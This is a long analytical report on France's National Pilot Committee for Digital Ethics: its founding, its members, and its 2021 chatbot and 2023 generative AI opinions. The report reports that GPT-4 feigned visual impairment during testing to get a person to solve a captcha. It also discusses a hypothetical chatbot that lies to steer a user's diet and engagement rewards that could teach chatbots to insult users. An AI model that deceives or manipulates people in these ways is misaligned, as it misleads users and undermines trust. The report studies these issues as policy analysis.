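# France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN) under Claude Kirchner

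## How the committee was set up, who sat on it and how it worked (2019 to 2023)

The National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique, CNPEN) was a French advisory body that worked from December 2019 until the government created a permanent successor in May 2024. Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist, directed it. Its members, mostly academics, advised ministers, companies and researchers on the ethical problems of digital technology, and adopted nine nonbinding opinions between 2020 and 2024. The committee matters to AI policy because of two of these opinions. The first, on chatbots, appeared in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The second, on generative AI, followed in July 2023 at a minister's request, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024.

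### Two older committees

The CNPEN took its form from one committee and many of its people from another.

The CNPEN inherited its format from the CCNE, the national ethics committee for the life and health sciences, which France created in 1983 after the birth of the first French IVF baby. The CCNE takes up a question either when a public authority sends it a formal request, called a referral (*saisine*), or on its own initiative, called a self-referral. It replies with an opinion (*avis*), a numbered text that its full assembly adopts. Decision-makers may follow the opinion or not, as the CCNE's president, the physician Jean-François Delfraissy, acknowledged in the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* for 2023 and 2024. He explained that some opinions still have influence because the CCNE runs public debates before Parliament revises the bioethics law, so its opinions can reach legislators while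 they are drafting. There was no comparable law for the CNPEN's opinions to inform.

Many of the committee's members came from the CERNA, a commission on the ethics of research in computing. Its first chairman, Max Dauchet, told its history in a chapter of the CNPEN's collective book, Germain, Kirchner and Tessier's *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022). The CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, and Inria, its institute for digital science, had each studied whether their field needed ethical oversight, with Kirchner coordinating Inria's study. Both studies concluded that computing should follow a path modelled on bioethics. The two institutes then agreed to share one commission under Allistene, the alliance of French public research bodies in digital science, and the CERNA opened in 2012. Dauchet admitted that it struggled at first to produce opinions, because its subjects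 drew less attention then and were harder to define.

### The letter of July 2019

By 2018 both Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, and the CCNE wanted a broader body than a researchers' commission. Villani gave ethics a large place in his report on a national AI strategy, and the CCNE offered in its Opinion 129 to help form a committee for digital questions. On 15 July 2019 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Delfraissy in a letter to launch one.

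The letter gave the new committee three jobs: to write on the ethical issues that digital technology raises throughout society, to help train people and make them aware of those issues, and to help prepare a lasting body. It also assigned three subjects. The founding press release of 2 December 2019, which the committee reprinted in the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), indicates what the founders thought was at stake in each:

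- Conversational agents, the programs that talk with people through telephones, online services or smart speakers. The worries were the handling of collected data, respect for the individual as against convenience, and the use of such agents to influence people.
- Autonomous vehicles, where the committee was to examine the tension between automation and human control and the division of responsibility between manufacturer, insurer and user.
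- Medical diagnosis with AI. Here one question was what risk a doctor or patient runs by not following an algorithm's advice.

The committee held its first plenary meeting on 4 December 2019. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that the pilot committee would give the CCNE's president a review of its work in 2021, and that the CCNE would then make recommendations on a permanent body. Germain and colleagues described the pilot, which ran for more than four years, as a deliberate experiment.

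Kirchner was an almost automatic choice to head the committee, because when the prime minister's letter arrived he was already chairing the CERNA and sitting on the CCNE, the two older committees. He had worked on the logical foundations of reliable and secure software, and *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), a press release from the successor committee, the CCNEN, lists his later posts. He was the first director of Inria's Bordeaux centre (2008 to 2010) and then ran research and technology transfer for the whole institute (2010 to 2014). He chaired Inria's operational ethics committee from 2012 to 2018 and the CERNA from 2018 to 2020, and was a member of the CCNE from 2017 to 2023.

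Kirchner's official title was director. Delfraissy remained president of the CCNE, under which the CNPEN worked, and sat on the new committee as an ordinary member. Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the aerospace laboratory ONERA, was deputy director.

### The members

The committee published 27 names in 2020. These people can be roughly grouped by main occupation using the biographies on the CNPEN website, though several would fit in two rows.

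| Background | Number | Members in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and robotics research | 9 | Gilles Adda, Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers, Gilles Dowek, Christine Froidevaux, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Claude Kirchner, Catherine Tessier, Serena Villata |
| Law | 5 | Theodore Christakis, Christophe Lazaro, Claire Levallois-Barth, Caroline Martin, Célia Zolynski |
| Medicine and health | 4 | Laure Coulombel, Jean-François Delfraissy, David Gruson, Emmanuel Hirsch |
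| Business | 3 | Karine Dognin-Sauze, Tristan Nitot, Jérôme Perrin |
| Philosophy, history, economics | 3 | Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum, Augustin Landier |
| Parliament, regulation, science outreach | 3 | Valéria Faure-Muntian, Jeany Jean-Baptiste, Gwendal Le Grand |

Five of them (Adda, Coulombel, Delfraissy, Kirchner and Martin) also sat on the CCNE. At least seventeen had made their careers in universities, graduate schools or public research institutes, including three professors at Sorbonne University. A few members came from industry, but none from a company that built large language models. Perrin was scientific director of the carmaker Renault, Nitot had co-founded Mozilla Europe and run the French search engine Qwant, and Gruson managed the Jouve group's health programme.

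Several members also sat on other bodies writing rules or principles for AI. Chatila belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Tessier to the group that prepared UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Devillers led European standards work on AI "nudges", techniques for steering people's behaviour. The committee's ideas could reach international texts through these members, but their overlapping roles make it hard to separate the committee's influence from their own.

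The committee's membership barely changed. The 2023 roster, at the back of the CNPEN's *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023), is the 2020 roster without Lazaro, a legal scholar at the Belgian university UCLouvain who also had training in philosophy and anthropology. He was already off the list by the time of the chatbot opinion, and nobody replaced him. The CCNE, by contrast, renews half its membership every eighteen months, and since a 2021 law it has had six members from associations. The CNPEN was given no such seats. With one exception, the members who met in December 2019 with smart speakers and self-driving cars on their agenda also had to consider ChatGPT in 2023.

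A smaller group wrote the two AI opinions. Devillers, who studies emotion in spoken exchanges between people and machines, and Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the atomic energy commission's Saclay centre, were rapporteurs (lead drafters) of both. Chatila, a roboticist, was in the chatbot working group and became a third rapporteur in 2023. Martin, a retired administrative judge, was a full member of both groups. The other members of the chatbot group were Adda, Villata and Zolynski. The other members of the 2023 group were Kirchner, Perrin and Tessier, and Adda was among the outside contributors. None of the committee's law professors joined the 2023 group, even though its opinion had a chapter on legal issues. Its legal experience came from a judge and a magistrate seconded to the economy ministry.

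Psychology was the most obvious gap in the committee's membership. Both AI opinions treat people's readiness to see human qualities in a talking machine as a central problem, but the committee had no psychologist or psychiatrist to say how strong that tendency is or whom it harms. Sociology also had little representation, although Germain was an anthropologist of religion as well as a historian. No member came from school teaching, a trade union or a consumer group.

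### From referral to vote

The CNPEN's procedure, which it described on a single page, closely followed the CCNE's. When the committee received a referral or chose a subject itself, it formed a working group, which could include outsiders, to prepare a draft. The full committee debated drafts at a monthly plenary, then voted. For shorter or more urgent matters, the members could issue a press statement or a "watch bulletin" instead.

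The amount of evidence the working groups gathered varied. For the CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021), the group held three hearings in the first half of 2020, with a Bordeaux specialist in sleep, addiction and neuropsychiatry, a sociologist, and a team from the recruitment software firm Easyrecrue. The first two partly filled gaps in the membership. The group also ran a public consultation with a long questionnaire from the summer until October 2020 and received about 100 responses. The members spent three working sessions reading the responses for arguments and chose not to tally the answers. This was a sensible way to use a self-selected sample, but it means the consultation doesn't show what the French public thought.

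In 2023 the group heard seven people: three officials, two Google employees, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face and a director of GENCI, the national supercomputing body. They were well informed about the supply side of generative AI. None was a teacher, psychologist or author, although the opinion included recommendations on education, users' attachment to machines and copyright.

The committee's opinions also differed in how long they took. The chatbot opinion took 26 months from the prime minister's letter to the vote on 15 September 2021. The committee published it on 9 November, the date on its press release, *Agents conversationnels* (CNPEN, 2021). The generative AI opinion took a little over four months from the referral on 20 February 2023 to the vote on 30 June. The committee published it five days later with a press release, *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative*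 (CNPEN, 2023). The pandemic partly explains why the chatbot opinion took so long. For the generative AI opinion, the members could build on what they had already written about chatbots, and they wanted to finish in time for the final negotiations on the AI Act.

For subjects they shared, the CNPEN and the CCNE formed a joint working group of volunteers, with one rapporteur from each committee. The two committees then voted separately.

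The committee had modest resources. Kirchner (2020) told a meeting of European ethics councils, in *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, that all the members were volunteers. By 2023 the committee had two offices in the CCNE's building, help from the CCNE's administrative staff, an earmarked share of the CCNE's budget and, from September 2022, one full-time drafter on a fixed-term contract. It adopted its internal rules in November 2020, six months after its first opinion.

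### The Covid-19 bulletins and the nine opinions

That first opinion was outside the three assigned subjects. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and a week later the committee decided on its own initiative to examine the ethics of digital tools in a health crisis. Its first bulletin, of 7 April, dealt with solidarity and digital tracking. The members asked public services to keep a staffed telephone line for people who could not manage online. They also wanted any tracking to have a short legal time limit and to stop automatically when it expired. The committee published two more bulletins in July, one on disinformation and one, with the CCNE, on telemedicine.

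On 30 April the health minister, Olivier Véran, and the minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, asked for advice on the tools the government planned to use as lockdown ended. The committee answered in two weeks. It called for continued testing, audits by trusted third parties and tracing apps that could work with one another, and warned that combining anonymised with identifiable data would make confidentiality harder to guarantee. On his last slide, Kirchner described the results of those months as "Good impacts but can (should!) be better".

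| No. | Date | Subject | Origin | Joint with the CCNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May 2020 | Digital tools for leaving lockdown | Ministers Véran and O | No |
| 2 | May 2021 | Autonomous vehicles | Prime minister, 2019 | No |
| 3 | 15 September 2021 | Conversational agents | Prime minister, 2019 | No |
| 4 | 23 or 24 November 2022 | AI in medical diagnosis | Prime minister, 2019 | Yes (CCNE Opinion 141) |
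| 5 | 28 February 2023 | Health data platforms | Unconfirmed | Yes (CCNE Opinion 143) |
| 6 | 26 June 2023 | Retroactive name changes in digital scientific documents | Inria | No |
| 7 | 30 June 2023 | Generative AI | Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | No |
| 8 | 20 November 2023 | Facial, posture and behavioural recognition | Self-referral | No |
| 9 | 29 February 2024 | Metaverses | Unconfirmed | No |

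Opinion 4 has two dates because the CNPEN (2024) gave 23 November in a press release, while the CCNE gives 24 November. Either way, the members finished the prime minister's original list almost three years after their first meeting.

The pilot committee's last two opinions covered subjects beyond language. The CNPEN's *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023), which the plenary adopted unanimously, contains 19 recommendations on systems that identify people or read their posture and behaviour. France was then debating security technology for the Paris Olympics. Ganascia, one of the rapporteurs, said that the opinion was meant neither to condemn nor to glorify the technology, and the recommendations do neither. The committee recommended that operators state every purpose openly and warn of possible bias, and that each trial follow a written protocol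 fixing its aims, participants and duration. Opinion 9, the CNPEN's *Métavers* (2024), concerns immersive virtual worlds and their effects on users, society and energy use. It passed without a dissenting vote.

By the end of 2021 the members had also begun to argue for a permanent committee. After two years of work they signed a manifesto, which they published in February 2022 at the end of *Pour une éthique du numérique*, a book of fourteen individual essays and five texts drawn from the committee's own inquiries. According to Germain and colleagues, the manifesto argued that digital technology obliges people to rethink humanism, that digital ethics is a field of its own with universal reach, and that France urgently needed a permanent committee, whose independence would be essential. The signatories had a stake in this last recommendation because it would continue their own work. The government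 issued the decree creating the permanent committee two years and three months after the book was published.

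## The 2021 opinion on conversational agents

Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum led the drafting of the committee's third opinion, on conversational agents, or chatbots. The members present adopted it unanimously in September 2021.

Most chatbots of the time followed strategies that programmers had written in advance, but the CNPEN looked ahead to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Its members already knew about GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable values), and LaMDA, which Google had trained on conversations. They thought such models marked "a real turning point". They made one technical mistake, writing that transformers learn without regard to word order, when the models process each word together with its position. The committee was right to focus its concern on transformers, and it asked for the ethical work to continue over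 the next three to five years.

### The consultation

The committee had put twenty questions to the public, most of them with a short scenario. The sources give different dates for the call. The CNPEN's own collection of its 2020 work gives 26 June to 31 October 2020, but the version that circulated abroad in July, in ISPR Presence News' *Call* (2020), had a deadline of 30 September. One annex of the opinion reports 96 contributions between July 2020 and January 2021, and another reports about 100 respondents between June and October. The committee probably extended the deadline, accepted some late answers and rounded 96 up. The exact number matters little, since the members did not tally the answers.

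Many respondents were academics in law or computer science, and others built chatbots or worked in banking, consulting, health or justice. They disagreed sharply about human-like machines. Some thought people could not use a chatbot without treating it as a person, while others wanted to stop chatbots from using the word "I". Developers accepted that a chatbot would sometimes be unable to give accurate information, but users saw its errors as bad design. Respondents widely agreed on the principles of transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

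### The recommendations

The opinion contains 13 recommendations on the use of chatbots, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. The members addressed the recommendations mainly to manufacturers and public authorities. They wanted manufacturers to limit the features that make a chatbot resemble a person, and to tell everyone who talks to it that it is a machine. A manufacturer that designs a chatbot to influence behaviour should first get the user's consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. Medical chatbots should not encourage excessive trust or let patients mistake them for a qualified doctor. Public authorities should regulate chatbots in toys for young children.

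In its design principles, the committee asked developers to use emotion detection and simulated empathy only as far as a chatbot's purpose requires. It also asked for chatbots that can save parts of conversations as evidence, which it admitted was in tension with protecting personal data. Several of the research questions concern effects that nobody had yet measured, including those of long-term use on people's beliefs, emotions and decisions.

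This list is weakened by having almost no limits that an inspector could check. A company that wanted to "limit personification" would not learn from the opinion whether a first name or a warm voice goes too far. The committee left this open on purpose because it wanted neither to allow anthropomorphism without restriction nor to eliminate it regardless of the consequences. In psychiatry, for example, some patients confide more easily in a chatbot than in a person because they feel it doesn't judge them. That is a fair reason for judging case by case, but this approach leaves the first judgment to companies that may profit from making their products seem human.

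### From projection to responsibility

The central argument runs through several chapters of the opinion. In order, it goes like this:

1. People spontaneously project human traits, such as thought, will and consciousness, onto anything that speaks to them in natural language.
2. Telling them that they are talking to a machine weakens this projection without removing it.
3. A machine cannot take responsibility for what it says, and nobody can hold it responsible.
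4. Users may nevertheless come to treat a chatbot as a responsible person, which would be a serious risk for society.
5. Manufacturers must therefore limit personification, and human beings must carry the responsibility.

To support its claim about projection, the committee cited ancient oracles and ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases back into questions, and people's tendency to equate such an exchange with human conversation is still called the ELIZA effect. Designers can strengthen the effect with a name, a tone of voice or a sentence such as "I am your doctor". The debate about insults also illustrates projection. Some respondents thought that insulting a chatbot was no worse than insulting a refrigerator, while others thought it degraded the person doing it. The committee leaned towards the second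 view, arguing that people cannot strip language of its human and social meaning just because they are talking to a machine.

To support the claim about disclosure, the committee observed that some users become emotionally involved even though they know what they are talking to. This is plausible, but the committee offered no measurement of how many users do so, how strongly, or how much a plainer design would help. The last gap matters most because removing names and voices may achieve little if language alone is enough to cause projection.

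The members wrote that a machine cannot be responsible because a language model has no lived experience and does not understand or reason as a human does. Many people would now dispute the claim about reasoning, but the conclusion holds without it, because even a system that reasoned very well would have no money to compensate anyone. Blaming machines also carries a practical danger, which the committee had raised in 2020 in its reply to a European Commission consultation. It recalled that the European Parliament had proposed a legal personality for robots in 2017. The European Economic and Social Committee had objected that manufacturers would no longer answer for their designs if the robot became liable instead.

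The committee divided responsibility among the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and tunes the learning, and the manufacturer who puts the chatbot on the market. Each party's share depends on the case. Developers and manufacturers always bear some responsibility, and users may be responsible if they misuse the system.

The argument is most open to attack here, because a machine's inability to answer for its words does not show that some person can. The committee itself described the causes of a learning system's decisions as "opaque by construction" and accepted that some consequences are unforeseeable. A critic could reply that nobody is to blame for some harmful sentences, because no one wrote them or could have predicted them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

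The opinion does answer this in its passage on lying, where the committee proposed to judge a manufacturer by the measures it took to limit manipulation, and to treat the absence of measures as a failure to anticipate the problem. By this standard, a manufacturer can be at fault even if it didn't foresee the particular sentence. The harder case is when a manufacturer took every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still hurt someone. In 2020 the CNPEN had raised the possibility of strict liability for high-risk AI, under which a company pays for damage even if it did nothing wrong, but none of the opinion's 13 recommendations takes this up.

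### The refused fast-food order

To show what manipulation might look like, the committee imagined a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user has not exercised enough. The committee asked whether the chatbot should lie and say the restaurant has run out, or explain in detail why the meal is medically unwise.

The committee discussed this case under nudging, an idea it credited to the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding or restricting the alternatives, as when a chatbot encourages exercise by mentioning the user's athletic friends. By that definition, neither the refusal nor the lie is a nudge, because both take an option away, and the lie also hides that it does so. The opinion would have been clearer if the committee had separated these cases.

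The committee began its moral analysis by considering whether the influence serves the developer's goal, the user's or the community's. A system designed around the average user's health may be wrong for the particular person ordering dinner, and the committee made the developer responsible for balancing the two. It considered manipulation less bad if most users agree that the aim is good for them, but added that it "remains morally problematic regardless of its utility". The committee did not condemn every lie, since people tell harmless ones out of modesty or generosity. It also noted that a chatbot makes no moral choice when it states a falsehood, so the manufacturer should be judged instead.

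The committee recommended informing users and obtaining their consent. This works well enough for the medical explanation, or for reminders that a user has signed up for, but badly for the lie about a restaurant's stock. Users won't believe a lie they have been warned about, and a general agreement to receive "healthy encouragement", given months earlier, hardly covers being lied to. The members recommended consent despite having seen the problem. They had asked in their questionnaire whether free and informed consent still makes sense when chatbots nudge, and an annex to the opinion raises the possibility that endless consent requests might turn consent into a legal fiction.

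### Deadbots

The chapter on deadbots, chatbots that imitate the speech of a particular dead person, is the most original part of the opinion. It contrasts two cases. In the first, a young Canadian man simulated conversations with his dead girlfriend using a system that a Californian programmer had built on GPT-3. The man said the chatbot seemed to perceive emotions and find the right sentence at the right time. OpenAI later restricted the programmer's access to the model.

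The other case is a Japanese service from 2018, which offered bereaved families a humanoid robot with a 3D-printed mask of the dead person's face. The robot reproduced only speech and gestures the person had recorded while alive. It worked for 49 days, the length of the traditional mourning period, and then stopped.

The committee's analysis implies that the text chatbot raises a harder problem than the robot, though the robot may look more disturbing. Unlike a recording, which preserves what a person really said, a language model produces new sentences that the person, at most, could have said. These sentences still affect the listener. After a run of familiar phrases, the chatbot may produce something offensive or out of character, leaving the mourner to wonder whether it was a mistake or meant something. The dead person cannot correct it, and it is unclear who should answer for the invented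 words.

Consent is also difficult, because a person who agrees to a deadbot before dying can't withdraw that agreement afterwards. Heirs might agree instead, but the committee noted that personal data is not transferable under current law. French law lets people leave instructions about their data after death, though it was not written with digital imitations in mind. Without a specific legal framework, the decision to use a deadbot is left entirely to the user, who is the person most likely to be grieving.

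Some respondents thought deadbots violated human dignity. In a footnote on that concept, the committee cited a 1995 decision by the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The court held that a mayor could ban "dwarf-tossing" shows on grounds of dignity, although the man being thrown had consented and was paid. A legislator could extend that reasoning to ban deadbots, even when the people they imitate had consented before they died.

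The committee recommended a broad public debate followed by specific legislation, rather than a ban. The rules would cover the dead person's consent, the reuse of data, and the chatbot's vocabulary, name and operating time. A time limit like the Japanese robot's 49 days would be easy to write into law, but the committee had no evidence on whether that or any other period helps people to mourn.

### Rewarding engagement

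The third case involves reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each result and adjusts itself to earn as much reward as possible over time. Chatbot developers often reward engagement, meaning the user's willingness to keep talking. They may measure it by the length of the conversation or by signs such as laughter, smiles and nods.

The committee raised the possibility that a chatbot rewarded for longer conversations could learn to insult people without any developer intending it. If users tend to reply to insults, each insult prolongs the conversation and raises the reward. The committee did not claim that anyone had observed this. Its real example, Microsoft's Tay, involved a different mechanism. Tay began making racist comments in 2016 after learning from internet users.

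The committee identified an important problem but did little about it. It called for research on testing chatbots during use and recommended that they not answer insults with insults, but none of its recommendations or design principles restricts using engagement as a reward. Its choice of insults as the example also drew attention away from a likelier result, which is that a system can keep people talking by being affectionate or agreeable. The committee warned of emotional dependence elsewhere, citing Gatebox, a Japanese company that sold a holographic "virtual girlfriend", but did not connect that warning with how developers train chatbots.

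### Disclosure and manipulation in the AI Act

The rule that users should know they are talking to a machine predated the committee's vote. California had required it since July 2019 for chatbots that sell products or try to influence voters, and the European Commission had included a general version in its draft AI Act of April 2021. The committee described both. The later law's agreement with the committee's recommendation therefore does not show that the committee influenced it.

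The final rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that providers must ensure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Less than two weeks earlier, the European Commission had approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The compliance company TrustArc summarised the test for "obvious" as what a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise, with special consideration for children and vulnerable people. The law firm William Fry described the Commission's reading of the exception as narrow.

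The CNPEN's version had no such exception. The larger difference is that the committee regarded disclosure as insufficient. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot usually knows that it is software but can still become attached to it. The committee recommended reducing personification, whereas Article 50 does not limit how human a chatbot may seem.

The law and the opinion differ more on manipulation. The 2021 draft prohibited subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Legislators added purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to the final Article 5, but only where these distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to a timeline by SAIG. The committee's consent rule covers all designed influence, harmful or not. The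 fast-food lie would probably fall outside the EU's ban because going without a hamburger is not a significant harm, although French rules on deceiving consumers might still apply. The ban is stricter than the committee's rule in one respect, because a manufacturer cannot avoid it by getting the user's consent.

The EU amended the act in July 2026 without closing this gap. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists two new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They concern non-consensual intimate material such as sexual deepfakes, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and do not address emotional dependence. The amendment also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, a category that included recruitment software in the 2021 draft. The committee had referred to those obligations when discussing recruitment chatbots.

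### Companion chatbots

COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, took up the CNPEN's warnings about attachment in *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), an opinion that also covers chatbots. It endorsed the CNPEN's recommendations and listed further concerns, including emotional dependence, addiction and withdrawal from other people. The endorsement was not fully independent, because two of the five people in the working group, Raja Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, were also CNPEN members.

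COMETS also wrote that the individual and collective effects of attachment were still unknown. It asked for large, long-term studies in realistic settings and for an observatory to collect data on how people use these systems. The CNPEN had asked for research on long-term effects three years earlier, so little had been learned about them while the products spread. The permanent committee discussed vulnerability again in a November 2026 report on generative AI.

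The best-known commercial case is Character.AI, an American service where people talk to invented characters. Futurism (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits do not prove that the chatbot caused the deaths or that the litigation caused the bankruptcy. But they concern the kind of relationship the CNPEN described in 2021, when it warned that constant interaction with a "virtual friend" could create dependency, especially in children.

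The opinion would have given such a company little specific guidance. The committee considered children mainly as users of toys and as pupils, and treated parental consent as a question of data protection. It proposed no age limits for companion chatbots and made no recommendation on what a chatbot should do when a user appears to be in danger. The general duty to respect vulnerable people's dignity and autonomy would apply, but a manufacturer could claim to meet it with almost any design.

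The committee wanted manufacturers to be held responsible for their chatbots, but a bankrupt manufacturer such as Character.AI may be unable to compensate anyone. Its records of intimate conversations can also pass to a new owner. In early December 2026 the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The CNPEN had warned in 2021 that records of vulnerable people's conversations could be sensitive, and had asked for legal rules on their collection, storage and use.

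## The 2023 opinion on generative AI

On 20 February 2023, less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, the digital affairs minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked the committee to examine the ethics of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. The CNPEN replied in June with its seventh opinion, which focuses on language models. Raja Chatila wrote it with Devillers and Grinbaum, the lead drafters of the chatbot opinion.

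The working group heard two Google employees: Ludovic Peran, a product manager for responsible AI, and Sarah Boiteux, who handled the company's government affairs in France. It also heard Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, where developers share open models, and Stéphane Requena of GENCI. The officials it heard were Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator, Emmanuelle Legrand of the economy ministry, and Henri Verdier, the ambassador for digital affairs. The CNPEN's French text also credits Célia Zolynski, a law professor on the committee, as a contributor, but the English translation omits her.

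The committee did not hear from anyone at OpenAI, although it wrote a good deal about the company's motives. It said that OpenAI's leaders were pursuing a "vision — or fiction" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), comparable or superior to human intelligence, and that talking about AGI in this way strengthened their position in debates on regulation. That may well be true, but it would have been fairer to hear the company first.

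### The recommendations

Ten of the 22 recommendations concern design and research, and the other 12 governance. Many are hard to disagree with, such as using good training data or measuring environmental impact. On copyright, the committee asked only for research and discussions between states. A few recommendations are open to dispute.

The committee asked companies and public authorities to be careful about how fast they adopt generative AI, and to assess it before and during use. It drew on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it was an ethical problem that people's technological power was growing faster than their ability to foresee its consequences. But the committee gave no standard for an adequate assessment, so a company could comply by writing a short memo.

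The committee was firmer about schools, where it wanted studies of the effects on teaching and on pupils' cognitive development before generative AI was introduced. But it knew that students were already using generative AI for their dissertations, and it didn't want a ban. Its recommendation could therefore hold back teachers while their pupils used the technology at home.

The members also warned designers against "over-policing" their models. They said restrictions should be proportionate to "proven risks", and designers should not alter a model's language more than necessary, particularly for regulatory or ideological reasons. Their concern is reasonable because a company's filters, and its instructions to the people who rate a model's answers, embody social values that no outsider checks. But "proven" is a demanding standard for a technology whose effects the committee itself considered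 unpredictable. A designer who suspected that a model encouraged self-harm would have to wait for proof. The advice is also in tension with the committee's recommendation that suppliers provide filters to reduce projection.

The committee said that before releasing a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), designers should study its unexpected behaviour, possibly with an independent "red team" that attacks the model to find its faults. It wanted the results published on the day of release. Publication would let outsiders check a company's safety claims, but it could also give attackers a list of unfixed faults. The committee did not say what a company could withhold.

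The committee was "convinced" that openness helps the development of language models, because outside researchers find weaknesses faster and more companies can compete. It recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of disinformation, and that others replicated it about six months later. The group had heard both sides, including Google, which the opinion lists among the more closed companies. Still, it set a weak condition for openness, requiring designers to be aware of the risks of misuse and to apply explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. A designer's awareness does not stop others from misusing a model, and a company can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

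The committee called for a "sovereign" centre for research and training on AI, science and society. It did not say who should pay for the centre or how its work would differ from that of existing institutes such as Inria.

### Numbers, meaning and truth

The opinion's most ambitious argument is about truth. Its technical premise is that a language model learns correlations between tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents them as numbers. Its philosophical premise is that a system that works only with numbers does not grasp what words mean to people, because only people can interpret them in the real world. The committee inferred that the meaning of a generated sentence is "exclusively that which humans project", and that the model does not assess whether the sentence is true. In its press release, the CNPEN concluded that since errors cannot be the machine's responsibility,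 the designer must answer for them and warn users.

The technical premise is correct, but the philosophical one doesn't follow from it. A description of a system in numbers leaves open whether the system understands anything, just as a description of a brain in voltages does. The committee also explained that language models rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts usually have similar meanings. If that is right, the numbers contain at least some information about meaning. The committee could reply that relations between words are not enough because something must connect the word "moon" to the moon. But people talk competently about many people and things they know only from others' words, such as the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

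A better objection is that a sentence in French or English has a public meaning even if whatever produced it understands nothing. The sentence can therefore be true or false, and anyone can measure how often a system gets things right. A thermometer's readings can likewise be accurate, though it understands nothing about heat.

The committee's example supports this objection. It reprinted a conversation in which a user asked Google's LaMDA when Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA answered that there was no evidence he had and, when asked again, that he had not. Two questions later, it stated that he had brought back moon rocks. These answers show an unreliable relation to the truth rather than none at all. The difference matters because designers can improve reliability, for example by rewarding correct answers during training or by letting a system check its answers through a search engine.

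The claim about meaning also affected how the committee described a behaviour that deserved more attention. In a test before its release, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The committee wrote that this created "the illusion it is lying or deceiving". Whatever was happening inside the model, the false statement could mislead someone. Designers who treat such behaviour as an illusion in the user's mind may try to correct the user's impression instead of the model.

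None of this undermines the conclusion about responsibility, because that conclusion does not depend on the claim about meaning. Employers are responsible for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees understand what they say. An AI company chooses the training data, decides when to release the model, earns the revenue and can withdraw the product. Those are sufficient reasons to hold it responsible. Basing its responsibility on the machine's lack of understanding is a little dangerous, because a company could one day claim that its model does understand and that the company is therefore no longer liable.

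The committee became more precise about who should be held responsible. It assigned legal responsibility to the providers of foundation models and to the companies that deploy applications built on them, and extended moral responsibility to the designers and developers.

### The technical claims

The committee repeated its 2021 mistake about word order, writing that a transformer learns regularities between tokens "without being influenced by their order". A model that ignored order could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The mistake is understandable because the attention mechanism, which weighs each token against the others, does ignore order when used alone. Two sentences later, the committee correctly explained that GPT models predict the next token from the preceding ones, which requires an order.

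The committee's doubts about growth were more defensible. It wrote that larger models would not necessarily perform better, and pointed out that Google's PaLM-2 had fewer parameters than its predecessor. This was a fair point about parameters, since DeepMind researchers had shown in 2022 that many models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. But it is weak evidence about growth in general, because a developer can use more computing power on a smaller model by training it on more data. Developers kept increasing the computing power they used, and models became far more capable.

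The description of AGI as an "unattainable" horizon has aged worst, because three years of rapid progress have made it much harder to defend. The committee gave no argument for it beyond citing books on apocalyptic thinking about technology, one of them by its own member Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. The committee did not need the claim, since talk of AGI can distract people from present problems whether or not anyone ever builds it.

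The opinion also contains smaller errors. It gives 512 as the length of the number lists that represent tokens in GPT-3.5, but that was the figure for the original 2017 transformer, and the largest GPT-3 model used 12,288. According to the press release, every prompt increases the machine's knowledge, but a conversation does not change the underlying model, although a company may later use it for training. The committee also called it technically impossible for a transformer to forget what it has learned, but a developer can retrain the model without the data in question, at great expense. This error could matter in court, because a company that must erase personal data should not be able to plead impossibility when the obstacle is cost.

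### How a text watermark works

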